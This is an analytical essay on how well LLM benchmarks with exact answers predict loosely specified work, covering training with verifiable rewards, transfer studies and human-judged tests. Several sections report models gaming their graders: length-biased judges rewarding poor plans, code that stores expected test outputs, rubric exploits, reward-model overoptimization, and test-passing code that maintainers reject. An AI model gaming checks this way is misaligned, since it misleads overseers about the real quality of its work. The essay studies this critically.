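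The general factor is less useful for deciding whether a new system is general, because we first have to know that the system resembles the ones in the sample. A company could build a language model that is much more specialised in mathematics than its predecessors, and its mathematics score would then overestimate its other abilities. We would need scores in several unrelated subjects, rather than a second mathematics test, to detect this.

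### What a benchmark measures

A test may predict other scores well without measuring what its name suggests. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability people take it to measure. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark has poor construct validity if models fail mainly because they put correct answers in the wrong format.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, the latest from 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks' makers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned disputed ideas such as harmlessness. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, although a gap of four points on a hundred questions can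 easily be due to chance. These percentages are approximate because reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately often.

Bean and colleagues also show how the choice of questions can limit what a score predicts. Students take the American Invitational Mathematics Examination without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on the exam would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

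Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81% relied at least partly on checking whether an answer exactly matched a stored one. If a factor study uses typical benchmarks, its general factor will mostly reflect performance on questions with exact answers. Kearns, for instance, used only multiple-choice questions.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should start with a theory of how abilities relate to one another. A nomological network maps these relations. It would link reasoning to tasks such as continuing a number sequence and judging whether a conclusion follows. People who reason well should also have good working memory (the ability to hold information in mind during a task), but not necessarily high emotional intelligence.

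Freiesleben suggests starting the map with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and the general factor at the top. After drawing the map, researchers would design tests for each task and combine the results into scores for broader abilities. They would then check that abilities which should go together correlate (convergent analysis) and that unrelated ones don't (discriminant analysis).

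The theory describes people, so it may not fit language models. Some studies suggest that models reason well but have poor working memory, a combination we would not expect from the theory. Either the tests are bad or models differ from people, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first. That is reasonable when so many benchmarks lack evidence of validity, but researchers who kept changing their tests until models looked like people would never discover that models have an unusual mix of abilities. Freiesleben accepts that the map of abilities may differ for models.

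A stronger general factor makes one benchmark score a better predictor of another, but it also makes discriminant analysis more difficult, because it is harder to say what either benchmark measures. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks whose scores correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. We would then have no evidence of a distinctly mathematical ability. Zhu's results come close to this, since every pair of benchmarks correlated positively and the work-like ones did not form a separate factor.

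### ARC-AGI scores and user preferences

Some evidence suggests that scores on problems with exact answers are poor predictors of performance on other tasks. In November 2025, Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily have higher ratings, and concluded that tests of intelligence are of little use for learning what users want.

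Dhar and colleagues present the comparison as a graph, with no correlation coefficient or significance test. We should also expect occasional reversals even from a good predictor. If two tests have a correlation of 0.72 and the scores follow bell curves, about one in four pairs of models will rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Dhar and colleagues would have to show that reversals were much more common than this.

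ARC-AGI-2 was also too hard at the time to separate most models. Even GPT-5 had scored below 10%, so weaker models were bunched close to zero, where small differences mean little. Repeating the comparison with ARC-AGI-1 today would not separate the leading models, because they get nearly everything right.

The votes also have faults. Kearns cites research showing that companies distorted the site's rankings by reporting results selectively. Voters may also prefer a friendly or well-presented answer to a more accurate one, and many everyday requests don't need the kind of ability that the puzzles test. A weak correlation could therefore result from problems with the votes or with the puzzles. The graph shows that puzzle scores can't replace asking users, but it doesn't show how well the scores predict users' preferences.

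### Predicting a score on an untested task

Under the one-factor formula, to estimate how a new language model will do on a task, we need the model's level on the general factor, as well as the constant $\mu_j$, the loading $\lambda_j$ and the typical size of the error for that task. We can get the model's level from its scores on other benchmarks, but we can learn the other three only by seeing how other models did on the task.

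A model's score on exact problems predicts its score on another test fairly well if many similar models have scores on both. The prediction is better when it uses scores from several subjects and when the models differ a lot in size or age. New tests of science questions or programming often meet these conditions.

Even when scores on two tasks are correlated, the correlation is mainly useful for predicting how models will rank, not how well they will do. From the overall ranking in *HumanSightBench*, a set of questions about pictures, you could have correctly predicted that GPT-6 Astra would be the best model at counting, but not that it would get most of the counting questions wrong.

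Performance on loosely specified tasks is harder to predict, though not always impossible. *AGC-Bench* (2026) gave creativity tests in six areas to 83 models and found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. This suggests that a model that does well in one creative area usually does well in the others. We can't infer from this how well a mathematics score would predict creativity, and the result depends on how the test designers chose to score creative work.

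Benchmark scores are a weaker basis for predicting performance on a task if nobody has scored any models on it. Suppose a company wants a model to plan its spring schedule and keep the staff reasonably happy. Without results from other models, the company doesn't know how good such plans are on average, or whether models that are better at mathematics write better ones. It would learn more by asking several models to plan last spring's schedule, using only what the managers knew at the time, and having the staff judge the plans.

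## Does training on checkable tasks improve loosely specified work?

To learn whether training a model on more mathematics would change its legal advice, researchers have to train it on one kind of task and test it on another, because correlations between benchmark scores don't show the effects of training. They call any resulting improvement transfer. Much of the recent progress on exact problems comes from training in which a program marks the model's answers, but no program can reliably mark loosely specified work such as a plan for the spring. If that training also improves loosely specified work, success on exact problems is better evidence of general capability.

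### Why checking can be easier than solving

To check a finished sudoku, you only need to confirm that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but solving one can take an hour. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Some are harder to check than to attempt. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

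Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem quick to mark, much as the stored labels do for ImageNet photographs.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make training easier:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
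- The result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei also claims that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that the rule has no time limit, so no failure so far could refute it. It is more useful as a prediction of where progress will be fastest. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes much the same prediction. He argues that progress depends on how far an AI can "practice" a task, and adds, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, that it must be possible to start again after each attempt.

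A spring plan meets almost none of these conditions. The manager and the staff may disagree about what a good plan is, and the results take months. A mild spring can make a bad plan look good, and nobody can run the same spring again with a different plan.

### One round of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, programming, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable areas. Suppose the problem is to work out a complicated kennel bill, and the stored answer is £84. One round goes as follows:

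1. The model writes eight attempts, with some randomness in its choice of words so that they differ. Each attempt contains reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program finds the final answer in each attempt and compares it with £84. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group.
4. It adjusts the model's internal values to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

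A common way to do the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each attempt receives a normalised reward, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the group, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

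$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(0.75)^2 + 6(0.25)^2}{8}} \approx 0.43$$

Each correct attempt therefore gets $0.75/0.43$, or about +1.73 before rounding, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The training program then changes the model's values slightly in the direction that increases

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes attempt $y_i$ when given problem $x$. The full method also limits how far one round can change the probability of a word.

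Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a false start in a correct attempt becomes more probable along with the useful steps. Over many problems, useful steps appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so training makes them more probable without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problems.

If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) dropped problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts and problems that a strong model never solved. They also dropped problems that the weak model solved more often than the strong one, because the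 stored answer was often wrong.

Cheng and colleagues kept about 54,000 of 162,000 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions after filtering that included removing duplicates and unsuitable questions. This was partly because they filtered the science questions more strictly, as both the questions and the checks were less reliable. Problems good enough for this kind of training can be scarce even in a subject with many definite answers.

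### What happens when the check is unreliable

Now suppose the model writes eight plans for the spring, two of them good. Another language model marks them and tends to give long plans higher marks. It gives a 1 to three long but poor plans and a 0 to the other five, including both good ones. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each of the three long plans gets an advantage of +1.29 and each good plan gets −0.77. Training will therefore make the model less likely to write the good plans.

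Training reinforces whatever answers pass the check, including those that exploit a weakness in it. This makes a model's work harder to check during training than work by someone who has never seen the marking scheme. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would tend to cancel out over thousands of problems, but a consistent preference for longer answers would reward length in every round.

Exact checks can have this problem too. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, verifiable rewards can fail only if a solution passes the check without being right. That exception is larger than "only" suggests. If a bug fix is checked by three tests, a program that stores the three expected outputs will pass them all.

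Training can raise scores even when the check is useless. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which random or even wrong rewards improved mathematical performance, particularly in Alibaba's Qwen models. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have drawn out an ability the models already had. Many of the main transfer experiments also used Qwen models, so part of the transfer may have the same explanation.

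### Two questions about progress

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where, beyond mathematics and programming, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in automatically graded areas will carry over to other tasks. With automatic grading, developers don't have to pay a person to mark every attempt, so they can do as much training as their computers allow.

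Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. A proposed way of making a chemical either works or doesn't, but someone has to try it in a laboratory. A poem that must meet certain constraints, on the other hand, has no single right answer. A program can quickly check whether it meets the constraints, but readers still have to judge whether it is good.

Training on checkable tasks should improve loosely specified work somewhat, because reasoning models learn to notice mistakes, try again, and break problems into parts. Those skills should help with a contract as well as an equation. But commercial products are poor evidence of this effect. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research writes reports from web pages, and Toner could not tell whether its ability came from earlier training on mathematics and programming or from large-scale training on browsing tasks.

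### Does mathematics help with anything else?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had learned mainly to predict text, on about 47,000 mathematics examples. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct answer, and another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. The table gives average percentage scores on three groups of four tests.

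| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and programming | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

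Both methods improved mathematics by a similar amount, but imitation badly damaged performance on the third group of tests. Huan and colleagues compared a resignation email from each model, counting the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 158 for the one trained by imitation. The 158 included many repetitions of "Wait", a habit from mathematical reasoning that is little use in such an email.

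The gains from reinforcement learning are uneven. More than half of the 21-point gain on other reasoning comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored only 10.7%. The imitator improved about as much on that test. On a test of following instructions, reinforcement learning raised the score only from 69.2% to 70.0%. All the tests in the third group also have stored answers or exact rules, so none is loosely specified in the way a spring plan is.

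Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the areas each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One model trained on programming gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other areas. If every model counts equally, that one accounts for about 40% of the average loss.

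Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with subjects such as law and medicine, which require more interpretation. Training on those subjects did help with mathematics and programming.

### Why the results clash

The main difference between the two studies is probably the starting point. Huan and colleagues began with a raw text predictor, while Hu and colleagues chose models built from versions that could already follow basic instructions. Suppose a raw model can work out 60% of a test's answers but gives a usable reply only half the time, so it scores 30%. Any training that teaches it to answer properly could raise its score to 60%, even if it learns nothing new about the subject. An equally capable model that already gives usable replies 95% of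 the time would rise only from 57% to 60%.

This would explain why mathematics training seemed to help so widely in Huan and colleagues' experiment, including on the planning test. Other differences could matter. The models Hu and colleagues tested were mostly smaller, and their developers had used various methods and data. Hu and colleagues also included tests in law and finance, which are further from mathematics than science and programming are.

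Cheng and colleagues suggest that transfer also depends on the text a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six areas, both one area at a time and all six combined. Mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another area. Logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables improved mainly when the model was trained on the same kind of task. Qwen2.5's earlier training text probably contained far more mathematics, programming and science than material from the other three areas, so reinforcement learning had more existing ability to draw out.

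The hardest tests improved little from training in other areas, even within mathematics and programming. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems instead of the full range of difficulty, its score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on the mixture of all six areas worked about as well in each area as training on that area alone, so including a skill in the training seems to be the most reliable way to improve it.

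### An unfamiliar programming language

Transfer could also mean using a familiar method in an unfamiliar setting. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, asked models to write simple programs in two rare programming languages. One has only eight commands and works by moving along a tape of memory cells and changing them. The other, Befunge, places commands on a grid that the program can cross in any direction. The prompt explained all the rules and gave examples.

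The models could easily have solved the tasks in an ordinary language such as Python. In the eight-command language, OpenAI's o1 succeeded on 95% of tasks that involved copying five characters but only 1% of those that involved sorting five items. GPT-4o, which lacks o1's extra training in reasoning, scored 0% on both. In Befunge, both models could usually write a program to print a two-letter word, but neither wrote a correct program for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two.

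Han and colleagues credit reinforcement learning for o1's advantage, but o1 had an advantage in only one of the languages. GPT-4o did slightly better than o1 at printing in Befunge. The two models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The results show that a 2024 model could know how to sort a list but be unable to do so in an unfamiliar language. Current models may do much better, especially as the tasks are now public and easy to check.

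### A direct test on open-ended requests

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to this section's question. In *Where and What to Reward?*, they trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 requests each, varying both the requests and the source of the reward. Some copies received a reward when their final answer matched a stored one. Others received a score from a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer.

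The table gives scores in per cent. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's answers. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length.

| Training requests | Source of reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
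| None | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions in many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems with an answer check raised the AlpacaEval score by about 26 points, so some of the benefit transferred. But chat training with a reward model raised it by 57 points, and did nearly as well as the mathematics training on mathematics and programming. More checkable questions didn't close the gap, since another team had trained the same base model on 46 times as many and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

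Using different methods, Yin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both found that training on loosely specified material helps with exact tasks more than the reverse. This may be because a good answer to an open-ended request often has to be correct as well as helpful, so a reward model's scores have to partly reflect correctness. An answer check does not measure clarity, tact or relevance.

The 26-point gain on AlpacaEval may overstate how much training on mathematics improves open-ended work, because the base model started at 4.3%. Much of the gain could come from learning to give a proper reply. Yin and colleagues showed that better formatting explains little of the improvement on MATH500, but they did not do the same analysis for open-ended requests.

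The chat-trained model may also have learned to write answers that score well with other models rather than answers people prefer. A reward model scored its answers during training, and another model judged the final test. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, and on another test the gap remained after an adjustment for length and formatting. The result is therefore good evidence about which training works better on short open-ended requests, but weaker evidence about how good the answers are. The study did not cover longer jobs, such as planning a season's work.

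### Making loose tasks checkable

Developers don't have to rely on transfer if they can find ways to grade looser tasks. For some office work, a program can inspect the result. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automated way to create tasks in which a model operates a computer. Each task has its own checking program $R$, which must satisfy

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the state of the computer at the start and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is an example of the finished state.

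These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the task is to delete the oldest appointment from a kennel's diary, and the program checks only that the diary has one fewer appointment. The program correctly gives 0 at the start and 1 for the example, but a model could also pass by deleting tomorrow's appointment. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage that tests and repairs the checking programs.

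Written work usually leaves no such state to inspect. A program can compare it with a reference answer, such as by counting shared phrases, but two excellent plans may share few. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), which also builds rewards from reference answers, notes that several earlier methods used only reference answers of about ten words.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts. A rubric for the spring plan might award three points for covering every shift, two for giving everyone a free weekend each month, and one for naming a replacement in case of illness. A judge model decides whether the plan meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the points:

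$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the plan meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A plan that meets the first two criteria gets $5/6$, or about 0.83.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) reported that training with rubrics improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall mark from a judge model. HealthBench also uses rubrics and a judge model, so the training closely resembled the test. Part of the gain could come from learning to satisfy rubrics rather than giving better medical advice.

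A model can exploit a rubric without breaking any of its rules. It could name the same person as the replacement for every absence, or give all the worst shifts to the newest employee. Adding criteria would prevent these tricks, but somebody has to notice them first. Toner says developers can only find out by trying whether a model's judgement will work for a given type of problem.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how much language models exploit their graders. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained language models to get high scores from the smaller models. At first, the large model's scores rose too. With more training, the large model's scores fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising, so the language models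 were getting worse at the task even as their grades improved.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to avoid judges by turning writing into a game. A program secretly makes one player a spy, and the other players try to identify the spy from what the players write. Because the program assigned the spy, it can mark the guesses exactly. Writers get a higher reward when fewer players suspect them. But the game gets its exact score by replacing the goal of writing well with the goal of avoiding suspicion, and writing that arouses no suspicion isn't necessarily good.

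### Why exact benchmarks test models where they are strongest

The experiments make it unlikely that training on checkable tasks improves everything equally. Suppose a share $w$ of all the tasks we care about resembles the training, and the training raises scores on those tasks by $\Delta$ points. If scores on the other tasks rise by $t\Delta$, the average score rises by

$$\bigl(w + (1 - w)\,t\bigr)\,\Delta$$

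If $w$ is 0.3 and $t$ is 0.4, a 10-point gain on tasks like the training raises the average by only 5.8 points. With the same $w$, the changes Hu and colleagues found (+2.87 points inside the training areas and −3.19 outside) would lower the average by about 1.4 points. A benchmark drawn only from the training areas would still show an improvement.

Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions. Benchmark makers want answers that can be marked quickly and without controversy, and developers want the same from training problems. Exact benchmarks therefore test a model mostly on the kinds of task that are easiest to train, so they are not a random sample of what it can do.

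The size of the resulting bias in the best models is uncertain, because most of the controlled experiments used small open models. Leading companies also train with human preferences and judge models, and they rarely publish how much of each kind of training they use. Their models may be much better at loosely specified work than a small model trained only on mathematics, but a high score on a benchmark with exact answers can't show whether they are, even if the questions are secret.

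## How well do the same models do loosely specified work?

To measure how well the leading models do loosely specified work, researchers have to give them such tasks and ask people to judge the results. Judging is the difficult part because people often disagree.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

Suppose two managers each read the same two plans for the spring and pick the better one. If each of them picks correctly with probability $a$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

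$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

because they are either both right or both wrong. If they agree 77% of the time, $a$ is about 0.87. A flawless judge would therefore match one manager's choices only 87% of the time. A model that matched 95% of them would have to be predicting the manager's mistakes as well, much as the best ImageNet networks learned the quirks of the original labels.

The calculation assumes that one plan really is better. If one manager cares most about costs and the other about free weekends, there may be no right answer.

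Testers can avoid the problem of agreement by using a measure they can count. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure "research taste" (which includes the ability to choose good projects), asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but the test's makers suspect that citations are a flawed measure, since a paper can gain them because its subject is fashionable.

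Another option is to compare models only with each other. GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks, works this way, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A panel of judges compares pairs of finished work, and the results produce Elo ratings like those of chess players. By the usual Elo formula, a model rated $R_A$ beats one rated $R_B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

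Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600, so a model rated 1800 should beat it in about 76% of comparisons. These ratings have no upper limit, but they don't measure whether the winning report is good enough to use.

### Can models pick the better research proposal?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, relied on human agreement and worked unusually hard to raise it. In the test they built at Anthropic, a model reads two AI safety research proposals and picks the one it thinks experienced researchers preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

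The researchers began with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted it. The researchers discarded the poor questions and added some of their own, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in response to these questions.

Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, judged the new proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, scored each from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

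The test included a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least 2 points apart and was strongly confident in both scores after the discussion. The team also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. This left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of the two researchers who had read the same proposals but had not taken part in that discussion. They drew one of the scores at random for each proposal, then checked whether the preferred proposal had the higher score. It did in 77% of cases, excluding ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

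The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both are among the strongest models at tasks such as the ARC-AGI puzzles.

Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With 92 pairs, chance can move a guesser's score by about 10 points either way, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically get nearly 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is better evidence that it has some ability, although no other model improved as consistently.

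Some of the models' mistakes had a recognisable cause. The table, from Baig and colleagues, separates pairs that answered different questions from pairs that answered the same one, and gives the results when the team hid the question. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
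| Claude Fable 5 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 65 | 33 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 59 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Researchers (estimate) | 76 | – | 82 | – |

When both proposals answered the same question, most models did worse than chance. They tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more closely, even though they were instructed not to concentrate on that. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points on average. There were only 18 such pairs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the models' written justifications also suggest that the question influenced their choices. 42% of the justifications were based on the question when both proposals shared it, compared with 5% when they did not.

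### What filtering for agreement does

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time when they were strongly confident and about as often as chance otherwise. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion were strongly confident. TASTE therefore tests models on unusually clear cases and can't show how they would do on proposals that researchers disagree about, which may include many of the most original ones.

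Baig and colleagues chose pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, without requiring anyone else to agree, so their filter doesn't guarantee people a good score as the one in *HumanSightBench* does. But they chose this type of filter partly because it raised agreement, so 77% may be slightly too high. They think their method underestimates agreement, however, since two people may use the 1–5 scale differently.

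In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the people, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the test's makers conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models had used few words of reasoning and had no web search. A score from researchers working alone on the same 92 pairs would make a better comparison. The 53% comes from all the pairs, including the unclear ones, so it doesn't provide that comparison.

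Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how an experiment would turn out, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. More time wouldn't necessarily resolve these last two kinds of disagreement.

### Judging arguments

Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments can't easily settle. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

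In the largest part, which carries 60% of the weight, models rate arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory (the theory of rational choice) and AI safety. Epoch AI explains that the score is 100 times the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' ratings. The designers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts differ in their ratings.

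A second part, with 20% of the weight, checks consistency. For example, a model shouldn't rate the kennel more likely to be both full and understaffed than to be full. The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers, mostly about choices that are evidence of how similar agents, such as copies of oneself, would choose.

The estimated ceiling for the whole index is therefore

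$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with a score of 73.6. Fable 5 got 98% of the multiple-choice questions right, so models have little room left to improve on the exactly scored part of the index, though they still have room on the human-rated part.

Opus 5 must be well above chance at rating arguments, because even with perfect scores on the other two parts, it would need a correlation of at least 0.56 on this one to reach its overall score. Yet it did no better than chance on TASTE. One possible reason is that an argument contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, while the value of a research proposal depends on what would happen if somebody carried it out.

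The labels also differ in that one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all 1,461 arguments, so a model could do well by giving ratings similar to those of a single careful rater. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments and then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total.

### Professional projects

Most jobs require people to produce something as well as judge it. In November 2026 Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis released the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test (MKA), a set of 200 private projects designed with specialists from 83 occupations. Each would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku*, in Spider's Web, describes a project in which the model receives floor plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building. It must check whether the doors, windows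 and other elements match, then prepare a presentation illustrating every inconsistency.

Projects have an average of about 70 yes-or-no criteria, according to IT之家's *谷歌联合 Artificial Analysis 推出 MKA 基准测试*. Factual accuracy accounts for 75% of them and visual design for 25%. An AI system opens the finished files and applies the criteria. In a check on 50 projects, it agreed with human experts on 96.2% of individual ratings. At that rate, it would disagree with them on two or three criteria in a typical project.

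Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 56.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%, but the differences could be due to chance. Each score is the weighted share of the harder criteria that the model met. A model that found half of the misplaced windows in every building would score about 50%, but an architect couldn't sign off on any of its work.

AA-Briefcase, the test built from thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and other office files, shows how large that difference can be. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria of any model at the time, but met all of them on only 3% of the projects. On 31 of the 91 projects, no model met even half. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed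 details that could be found only by combining several sources, which a busy manager could easily miss too.

Meeting every criterion is a strict standard, though. A professional who met each of 70 independent criteria with probability 0.98 would meet all of them on only 24% of projects.

The criteria also make the work more tightly specified than it looks. Experts decided beforehand what a good result contains, as with the rubrics developers use in training. A model loses points for overlooking something on their list but earns none for noticing that the client has asked for the wrong report.

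### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a direct comparison, because people can review the same code that an automatic test has already graded. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do by themselves, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems in which a model proposes a change to the code and the project's tests check it. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by language models.

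The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so their judgement was inconsistent or had become stricter. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers' approval rate for the models' work was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was poor, others because it broke something elsewhere, and others because it didn't do what it was meant to.

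The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because they couldn't try again after getting the maintainer's comments, as a human programmer normally would.

METR had found a larger difference in a small 2025 study of 18 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on about 38% of them, but METR judged none of the passing code ready to use without changes. Benchmark makers have since begun to adopt this stricter standard. For example, the private programming test FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

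Research is even harder to grade with a test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. Agents are language models that use tools and work through many steps without help. These agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, ended similarly.

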